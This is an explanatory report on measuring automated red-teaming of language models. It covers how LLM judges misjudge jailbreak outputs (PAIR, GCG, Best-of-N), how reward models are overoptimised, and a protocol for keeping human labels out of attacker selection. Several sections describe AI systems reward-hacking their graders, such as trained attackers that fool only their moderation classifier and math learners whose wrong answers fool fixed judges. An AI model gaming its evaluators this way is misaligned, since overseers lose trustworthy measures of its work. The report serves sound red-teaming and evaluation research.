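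Another approach is to have one model pick the top response and a different model judge it. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this design with using one judge for both jobs. With separate models, the judge has one chance per request to raise a false alarm instead of 100. This protection weakens if the two models make the same mistakes.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested judges on the kind of response that a score-driven campaign collects. It drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both undisguised and through four attacks (PAIR, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE and Best-of-N). GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's score to steer its search. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

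The StrongREJECT judge scored every output, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. They graded each output from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or above counted as harmful. The grades measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful. The authors labelled 2,370 outputs, and annotators recruited through the company Labelbox, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272. The authors reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

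StrongREJECT was probably wrong about 78% of the labelled responses it had flagged, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper gives two totals, 6,642 and 6,442. The two batches add up to 6,642, so the other figure is probably a misprint. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are probably swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The harmless share can't be 22%, because the paper says the number of responses falls with each step from grade 1 to grade 5, so grades 1 and 2, the harmless ones, must contain at least two-fifths of the responses.

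Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The main comparison used 2,746 responses. Half of the responses for every pairing of attack and target were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate on those from Gemma 27B. The attack was the same, so the gap reflects the targets' responses. Responses from smaller targets were slightly harder to judge overall.

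Moving the cutoff would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff. Guessing would give an AUC of .5. JailJudge's AUC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from .48 for GCG-REINFORCE to .64 for GCG.

These figures do not describe all outputs, because the labelled set excludes everything that StrongREJECT passed as harmless. If a campaign produced 900 plain refusals that a judge always classified correctly, and 100 flagged responses that it classified correctly 55% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy would be 95.5%. But a planner that favours high scores will collect more and more flagged responses, so attacker selection depends heavily on the judge's accuracy on those responses.

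The paper also tracked the human grades as the attacks progressed and found that they stayed roughly level. It suggests that the attacks may be optimising against noise in the judge. But people graded only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the result shows only that flagged responses did not become more harmful, though later stages could still have produced more of them. Because the share of flagged responses that were harmful stayed roughly level, StrongREJECT's precision did not clearly fall during these attacks.

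### Correcting the success rates, and counting votes

Best-of-N dropped from first to last among the attacks when Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates for precision. The formula for repeated attempts would predict this, because an attack that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm.

The correction assumes that each success is based on a single flagged response. If a request has ten flagged responses, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%, so the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. Mistakes on the same request probably have a common cause, so confidence would grow more slowly than in this calculation. The reversal still shows that one flag from Best-of-N is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the attack elicits the fewest harmful responses over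 thousands of attempts.

Agreement among the judges did not mean a verdict was reliable. On several requests the four judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong, and their average score did not clearly correlate with the human grades.

A further test measured a judge's accuracy on responses that all the other judges had misclassified. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30% and a third's from 51% to 23%. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, accuracy would have stayed about the same. The way the responses were selected probably strengthened this pattern, since StrongREJECT had already scored all of them highly. For ordinary refusals, agreement between judges would be much better evidence that a label is correct.

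The paper offers a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. The authors chose those requests by the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so the 70% is probably somewhat optimistic for new responses. A campaign limited to them would also leave out the harms that judges are worst at recognising.

### Good agreement, poor choices

A scorer can agree reasonably well with a reference across a whole dataset and still choose badly among the responses to a single request. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset, which measured quality rather than harm.

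The correlation across all answers was .47. Between answers to the same prompt it was .27. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. The paper's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's pick} - \text{average quality}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{average quality}}$$

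Recovery was 21.0%. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge that gives lower scores on prompts that tend to get poor answers will have a good overall correlation, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Pooling attackers can inflate kappa for the same reason.

Coarse scores were another obstacle. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate test with 7,000 pairs, asking the judge which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, but some pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easier. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

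Easy cases also made the judge look better than it was. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to .82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but it left recovery almost unchanged, so it did not help the judges choose. For the same reason, correcting a campaign's average severity doesn't undo choices the planner made using the uncorrected scores.

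In a smaller test with 500 prompts, better judges had higher recovery, ranging from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, the best of the five. Landesberg studied a single choice with a fixed judge, so the results don't show what happens when a system keeps learning from the scores.

### Training an attacker on the score

A planner that selects among fixed attackers changes how often each one runs but not what any of them does, so in the two-attacker example precision can't fall below 17%, the figure for B alone. An attacker that trains on the score can change its behaviour. It may find kinds of response that the scorer handles worse than anything in the validation sample, in which case precision could fall below 17%.

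*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of this problem. It studies ordinary chatbot training, in which a reward model predicts which answer people would prefer and the chatbot learns to score well on it. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against a small model and checked the results with the large one.

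Both scores rose at first, but with enough optimisation the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this stage overoptimisation, where a higher measured reward goes with a lower true one. The two-attacker example also meets that definition, although it involves no training.

One form of optimisation was to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The large model's score then followed the curve

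$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, *α* sets the initial gain, and *β* sets how quickly errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then declines. The distance grows slowly with the number of answers, from 1.2 for 10 to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so quality began to decline later.

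Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a selected answer's score can overstate its quality. The first is random error, which means the top-scoring answer wins partly by luck. If errors vary as much as true quality does, only about half of an apparent gain is real, but more selection still helps, so random error can't explain a decline in quality. They attribute declines mainly to a second cause, which is that the reward model's score no longer tracks quality on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. The second cause is more worrying for a red team because it makes a scorer's accuracy on earlier responses a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones.

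The experiment used a model as its reference, so it shows how one model's score diverges from another's. It does not capture cases where the reference model and people disagree, and it is not specific to harm.

### An attacker that satisfied only its own grader

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) saw a related problem in red teaming at OpenAI, described in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo, using a moderation classifier both as a reward and to measure success. A second grader checked whether each response met the specific goal set for that attempt.

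An attacker rewarded mainly by the classifier succeeded 96% of the time according to that classifier, but never according to the goal-specific grader. A high success rate on the reward is therefore weak evidence of success at a goal that the reward leaves out. The classifier was not necessarily wrong, since the responses could have been harmful in some other way.

Even when the reward averaged the two graders' scores, attackers scored 79% to 89% on the classifier but only 3% to 15% on the specific goals. Beutel and colleagues found that these attackers mostly optimised for the classifier and largely ignored the goals. They warned that using automated graders for both reward and evaluation could credit an attacker for finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, and called this an open problem.

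### How fast a judge can fail

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) measured the process on school mathematics, where a program can check most answers. Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve problems. Their only reward came from another language model, the judge, which was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and which stayed fixed during training. The study covered 12 combinations of learner and judge, with two to four runs of each.

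Wang set each judge's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then tracked how many wrong answers it accepted. These are the results for the smaller learner, which began with an accuracy of 33%:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Learner's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
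| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points at any check in any of the 12 combinations. The judges' approval of the answers to those problems rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. For example, the 3B Qwen judge's approval of the smaller learner's answers rose from 57% to 91%. The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic slip, not strange text that a person would notice at once.

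Wang repeated the training as a control, with true correctness as the reward. The larger learner's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge's reward was the reason it didn't improve in the original training. The smaller learner's gain of 2.2 points could have been chance, so its failure to improve in the original training may be due to the short training. But its accuracy was still 32% at step 150 of the control, so the training method alone does not explain the falls to 9% and 2%.

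Judge hacking began quickly, typically within 13 to 49 training steps by the more sensitive of Wang's two thresholds. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its learner was fooled sooner, which contradicts the theory that hacking starts later when the judge is more capable relative to the learner. The judge's own accuracy was a better predictor of the final level of errors. Judges with a higher AUC before training accepted fewer additional wrong answers by the end (rank correlation −.69). The twelve combinations tested are too few to rule out the learner's relative capability as a factor.

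The numbers may not carry over to red teaming. The judges had at most 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no without reasoning first, and current frontier models should be harder to fool. In red teaming, the target also writes the text that the scorer grades, so the attacker can influence it only indirectly, which may make the scorer's weaknesses harder to exploit. Still, a judge that accepted 16% of wrong answers before training accepted 47% after it, so a check made only before training would have missed most of the problem.

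### Would more judges, or better ones, solve this?

A natural response is to average several judges, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out when this helps. If each of *J* judges has errors with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

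Averaging five judges' scores reduces the error variance by 80% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 40% if the errors have a correlation of .5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges could not reduce the variance by more than half, because averaging does not remove the errors that judges share.

Selection then exploits what is left. If *v* bounds the spread of the remaining error, choosing the highest-scoring of *K* responses overstates its quality by at most

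$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, apart from any constant bias. With *σ* = 1, this limit is 2.1 for one judge choosing among 10 responses. For five judges with a correlation of .5 choosing among 100, it is 2.4. Ten times as many attempts can therefore use up the protection that four extra judges provide. The formula assumes that extreme errors are rare, and it covers an attacker that adapts only if this remains true as the attacker learns.

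Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge adds a point to any confident-sounding response, their scores are identical to those of unbiased judges grading responses that deserve the extra point. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so a campaign that uses human review only when judges disagree will miss the judges' shared errors.

The main test used mathematics problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and combinations of up to five judges chose one. The average of all five judges' scores picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. A perfect chooser would have reached about 37%. The best single judge clearly overrated its picks by more than the five-judge average did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining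 scores picked significantly better solutions than a plain average. Only 3% of the solutions were correct, so the test resembles a search for rare severe responses, though it used one weak model and one kind of task.

Wang also checked whether answers that had fooled one judge would fool another, by having Llama 3.2 3B rescore wrong answers from training with the Qwen judges. Answers that had exploited the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, but those that had exploited the two stronger ones raised its acceptance of wrong answers by 7% to 36% of the possible increase. Some of the answers counted as fooling the strongest judge were correct, but the checking program had misread them. A second judge would therefore catch many of the wrong answers that fool the first, but perhaps fewer as the first judge improves.

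Better judges help, and sometimes they are enough. In the two-attacker example, reducing both false-alarm rates by 60% would give A the higher reward and send the planner to the right attacker. Within each model family that Wang tested, the larger judge was also fooled less. But size was a poor guide across families. In the table, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. A team can't infer from a judge's size, or from its accuracy before the campaign, how well it will grade the responses that selection favours, so the team needs human labels on a weighted sample from the campaign itself.

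## How are evaluation labels kept out of attacker selection?

Human labels from a campaign give a fair estimate of the scorer's accuracy only if they had no influence on that campaign. Suppose a team labels 100 responses halfway through, notices that the scorer overrates one attacker, and reduces that attacker's rewards. This may improve the rest of the campaign, but those 100 labels now make the scorer look more accurate than it is, because the team has already corrected the errors they revealed. Any influence of evaluation labels on what they are supposed to measure is called leakage.

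### A protocol for one campaign

1. Write a dated plan. List the attackers, the target, the online scorer and its cutoff, the planner's rule, the number of attempts, the offline judge, the design of the human-labelled sample and the main statistic.
2. Finish all tuning. Adjust the scorer and the offline judge on the tuning set, then save their exact versions.
3. Run the campaign. Let the planner read only the number of attempts per attacker and the online scorer's grades. Give it no human labels and no grades from the offline judge.
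4. Log every attempt, including failures. Keep the request, the response, any actions, the raw score, the versions of the attacker and scorer, and whether the planner chose the attacker by its rule or at random. Log manual changes too.
5. Stop at the planned number of attempts. Copy the log to read-only storage and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
6. Draw the human sample from the frozen log and have people label it without seeing any scores. Run the offline judge on the same log.
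7. Lock the labels, then open the scores and compute the planned statistics.
8. Report every attacker and judge in the plan, and describe any departure from it.

The ban on human labels in step 3 applies to people as well as software. A researcher who reads the labels and then edits an attacker's prompt has leaked them, even if the planner never opens the file. If an attacker is an AI agent that can open files, the labels should be stored on a system it can't access.

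The plan should also cover failed measurements. Liu and colleagues give no reward when the target returns nothing or the scorer's output is unreadable, then leave those attempts out of training and count them separately.

People can start labelling before the campaign ends, as long as every response has a fixed chance of entering the sample and nobody who can change the campaign sees the labels. If the team has to change the scorer midway because of a bug, it should treat the attempts before and after the change as two campaigns, each with its own labels.

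### When the online and offline rankings differ

In this invented example, people labelled a random 60 responses from each of two attackers.

| Attacker | Online scorer | Offline judge | Human labels | 95% interval for human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 18% | 15% (9 of 60) | 8–26% |
| B | 26% | 24% | 25% (15 of 60) | 16–37% |

The online scorer ranks A first, but B ranks higher on both the offline judge's scores and the human labels. B leads by 10 points on the human labels, but the margin of error on that difference is 14 points, so the order is uncertain. The team should publish all of these figures, treat the human labels as the main evidence, and say that B probably leads but that A could still be slightly ahead.

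Reading the responses on which the two automated scores disagree may explain the difference. The team should do this after computing the planned statistics, and should use what it learns only in the next campaign.

### Leakage through ordinary decisions

Labels can leak without anyone giving them to the planner. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list several common ways to overfit a held-out dataset, including reporting only the best of many predictors and using the data to decide when to stop. A red team can make the same mistakes:

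| Decision made after seeing labels | How it distorts the result | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward cutoff | The cutoff fits the labelled responses, and later attempts depend on it | Choose the cutoff on the tuning set |
| Drop an attacker | The scorer's worst errors may disappear with it | Report every attacker in the plan |
| Choose when to stop | The campaign ends when the results look good | Fix the number of attempts |
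| Pick a checkpoint (a version of the attacker saved during training) | The best-looking version was partly lucky | Pick it with other labels, then label new responses |
| Report the offline judge that agrees best | The best-looking judge was partly lucky | Name one judge in advance, or report them all |

Some of these distort the results much more than others. In the earlier weighted-sample example, the scorer missed most of attacker B's severe responses, so dropping B after seeing the labels would raise the reported sensitivity from 80% to 94%.

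Picking a checkpoint by its labeled results can distort the severity rate just as badly. Suppose a team saves ten checkpoints of an attacker, each of which elicits severe responses 20% of the time, and labels 30 responses from each. The checkpoint that scores highest will have a measured severity rate of about 32% on average.

One extra chance to stop adds less bias. Suppose a scorer agrees with people 80% of the time. If the team stops at 50 labels when agreement is at least 80%, and otherwise labels 50 more, it will report 81% agreement on average. The bias grows if the team checks more often.

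*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) replaced its judges' rubric after comparing the judges' verdicts with 1,100 human labels, then reported the new rubric's accuracy on the same labels. A rubric written to fix judges' errors on one set of labels will usually do somewhat worse on new ones. Luck alone could add very little to the reported accuracy, because there were only two rubrics and so many labels.

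### The best of 20 configurations on 50 labels

Suppose a team tries 20 configurations of a scorer, such as different prompts and cutoffs. Each agrees with people on 80% of responses in the long run, and their errors are independent. The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so on 50 labels the winner should score about

$$0.80 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{50}} \approx 0.906$$

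The exact binomial average is slightly lower, at 89.9%. The winner appears to be wrong about 10% of the time, when it is really wrong 20% of the time and no better than the other 19. More labels reduce the inflation but don't remove it:

| Labels | One configuration | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| 100 | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| 300 | 80% | 83% | 84% |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the best of 20 candidates. If each candidate's true accuracy is 80%, the best one matches at least 46 of 50 labels about 31% of the time. The Wilson interval for 46 out of 50 is 81–97%, which excludes the true 80%.

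Real configurations usually share many errors, which reduces the inflation in the winner's score. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is about seven points instead of ten.

### Limiting what each query reveals

In the calculation above, the team tried a fixed list of configurations. In practice, it would look at each result before writing the next prompt, and so gradually fit the scorer to the quirks of those labels. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem. *The Generic Holdout* states that the number of questions a dataset can support grows exponentially with its size if the questions are fixed in advance, but only linearly if each question depends on earlier answers.

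Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, in which a program called Thresholdout controls the team's access to the validation labels. The program measures how well each scorer the team submits agrees with the human labels in both the tuning set and the validation set. If the two results are close, it returns the tuning result, so the team learns only that they were close. If they are far apart, it returns the validation result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy results, it stops answering.

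For example, if the threshold is 7.5 points and a scorer has 86% agreement on the tuning set and 84% on the validation set, the program would normally return 86%. If agreement on the validation set were 70%, it would return about 70%. The program also adds noise to the threshold to hide the effect of any single label. This is harder with a small set because each label has more influence on the result.

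*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a method for machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see how they score on hidden labels. The method shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so entrants learn almost nothing about the hidden labels from small, lucky gains.

One version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Suppose a team has 50 labeled responses, and on 20% of them either the old scorer or the new one is right, but not both. The team would see the new scorer's score only if it were right on at least four more responses than the old one.

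Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but these require far more labels than a red team is likely to have. This table shows how many labels would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 10 points when a team tries 20 configurations.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| List all 20 configurations in advance | about 330 |
| The Ladder (guarantee covers only the best score so far) | about 28,500 |
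| Thresholdout with the smallest possible budget | about 1.1 million |

The Ladder's guarantee allows an error of up to 46 points with 300 labels and up to 87 with 50. Giving several people separate access weakens the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

The guarantees cover the worst case, and both methods may do much better in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated an entrant who deliberately exploited a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real competition with 3,600 leaderboard labels. The ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. Neither experiment tested the Ladder with as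 few as 50 to 300 labels.

The Ladder also does not remove the effect of luck on the winning configuration's score. Blum and Hardt prove that for *k* configurations and *n* labels, no method can guarantee an error in the best score smaller than some multiple of √(log *k* / *n*), even if the team fixes every configuration in advance.

Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simpler program that answers only yes or no and limits the number of yes answers. This approach can work with 300 labels. In red teaming, one person could keep the validation labels, tell the team only whether each scorer passed or failed, and stop at the first pass. Until then, the team knows only that every scorer so far has failed, so its choices are the same as if it had listed all the scorers in advance. It therefore needs only as many labels as a fixed list would, which is far fewer.

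Suppose the team can submit up to 20 scorers and wants no more than a 5% chance of passing one whose true agreement is 80% or less. These are the pass marks it needs:

| Labels | Pass mark | Chance that a scorer with 90% agreement passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 correct | 11% |
| 100 | 91 correct | 45% |
| 300 | 260 correct | 97% |

The test would reject most good scorers with 50 labels but works well with 300, though the team learns only whether a scorer passed, not its precise accuracy. Using each validation set once is still the simplest approach for a small team.

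### How real campaigns separate the two scores

*ARES* keeps human labels out of selection but relies on an LLM judge in several places. It looks for failures in a chatbot and in the reward model used to train it, then retrains both. Each ingredient of an attack prompt has a weight *w*, and a successful attack raises the weights of its ingredients:

$$w' = \min\left(w\left[1 + 0.2\,\frac{s}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{m}{40},\,1\right)\right],\ 0.15\right)$$

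Here *s* is the judge's grade from 0 to 5, and *m* is a score from the reward model. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Before rescaling, and ignoring the cap of 0.15, a grade of 5 raises a weight by 20 percentage points more than a grade of 0 does, and a grade of 1 raises it by 4 points more.

Parts of this design follow the protocol. The first 500 rounds sample the ingredients uniformly, so a team could check the judge on responses that the judge's grades had not helped select. The campaign also stops at a fixed limit of 4,000 failures or 15,000 attempts, although the judge's grades help determine when it reaches 4,000 failures.

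Three security researchers labelled 100 random responses from the search and agreed with all of the judge's safe grades and 96% of its unsafe ones. The paper presents this check as an answer to reviewers' concerns, so the labels probably came too late to affect the search.

The researchers labelled responses only as safe or unsafe, so their check can't test whether a response scored 5 is really worse than one scored 1, even though this difference affects which attacks the search runs next. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 100 responses the judge had graded safe. If it was only ten, the judge could agree with the human labels on all of them and still be right about as few as 69% of its safe grades overall.

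The judge may also affect the final results. According to the paper, the judge is used only during the search, and the chatbot's training reward comes from the repaired reward model, so the chatbot doesn't train directly on the judge's grades. But the reported safety rates also come from an LLM judge, and the paper refers readers to the same prompt. If the judge misses one kind of harm, that harm could be missing from both the training examples and the final failure rate. The 100 human labels came from the search, so they don't directly test the judge on the retrained chatbot's responses.

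*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) separates the search from its evaluation more clearly. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, maintains four conversations and proposes two next messages for each. A ranking method then selects the four most promising of the eight resulting conversations. After 12 turns, a judge scores every reply, and the highest score becomes the result.

One ranking method uses Claude Opus 4.8 to forecast how strongly the target will show the behaviour in later turns. Another uses a value probe, a simple formula that predicts future judge scores from the target's internal activity. A third is random selection. For Gemma 3 27B, the largest target in the main comparison, the average results over 18 behaviours were 0.76 with Opus, 0.80 to 0.81 with two kinds of probe and 0.72 with random selection.

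In this comparison, Sonnet 4.6 judges the finished conversations, whereas the search uses an Opus judge. But both are Claude models, and they receive the same message apart from the final question, including the same description of the behaviour and the same rubric where one exists. Sonnet 4.6 is also the attacker. Because it is the attacker under every ranking method, this overlap is unlikely to explain the differences between the methods, but it could affect the overall level of the scores.

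The probes also depend on LLM judges, because they were trained on LLM judges' scores. If a judge consistently overrates one kind of reply, a probe trained on its scores will tend to steer the search towards such replies. The probes' small lead over Opus could mean that they find more of the behaviour or that they better predict what a judge will score highly. Human labels on the highest-scoring replies from each method would help to tell which.

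Jao and Lampinen also describe two checks for a different kind of leakage, in which a judge reacts to the purpose of the test instead of the target's behaviour. In the first, they remove all of the target's replies, and the scores should then fall to the minimum. In the second, they remove the behaviour's name and the attacker's instructions and see whether the scores change. A red team can run both checks on an offline judge without human labels.

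*Red-Bandit* uses Llama Guard for its rewards but measures success with refusal phrases and the HarmBench classifier. The paper calls this separation essential for preventing inflated results.

### Using the labels to improve the next reward

Withholding the best labels from the scorer can seem wasteful, because using them to fix a poor reward could be more useful than measuring precisely how bad it was. A campaign with a poor reward may use thousands of attempts on the wrong attackers.

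A team can use the same labels to measure one version of the scorer and then to tune the next. Suppose it labels 150 responses from each campaign. It uses the first 150 labels to measure the first version. Once it has reported that result, it can add those labels to the tuning set and use them to write a second version. It then runs the next campaign with the second version and measures it against 150 new labels. If the team needs a tuned scorer for the first campaign, it can label a separate pool of responses beforehand and use all of those labels for tuning.

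Liu and colleagues show how a team can compare replacement scorers between campaigns. They tested three decision models (Jev, Laya and CLM-8B) on stored turns that Opus 4.8 had graded. Laya was trained on 48,538 turns. They chose its cutoff on another 5,959 and tested it on 6,038 more, so the test turns did not influence the cutoff. Opus was known to record false successes, so agreement with its grades could not show that a replacement was better.

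Jev's results show why a revised scorer needs fresh labels. It ranked turns much as Opus did, with an AUC of .974, but its cutoff was so strict that it recognised only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had credited. With a looser cutoff, it would recognise more of them but might also accept more false successes. The team could use the false successes it had already reviewed to choose a better cutoff, but those would then be tuning data, and the team would need new human labels to measure the result.

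A good result on stored transcripts is only a first step. Laya's test set contained new attacks but no entirely new training runs, and an attacker trained on a new reward may learn to produce responses unlike any in the old logs. Liu and colleagues therefore call for tests on held-out runs, broader independent labels and a trial of the new scorer as a live reward before it replaces the old one.

### Problems that separation cannot fix

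Keeping the labels separate protects the measurement but doesn't improve the reward. In the earlier two-attacker example, a separate human sample could reveal the scorer's false alarms. But the stronger attacker would still have made only 50 of the 1,000 attempts, and correcting the scores can't recover the severe responses it might have elicited with more attempts.

Hiding an offline judge's grades from the planner does not make that judge independent of the online scorer. If both wrongly rate a harmless style of response as severe, an attacker that elicits this style will receive high rewards during the campaign and still look successful after offline rescoring.
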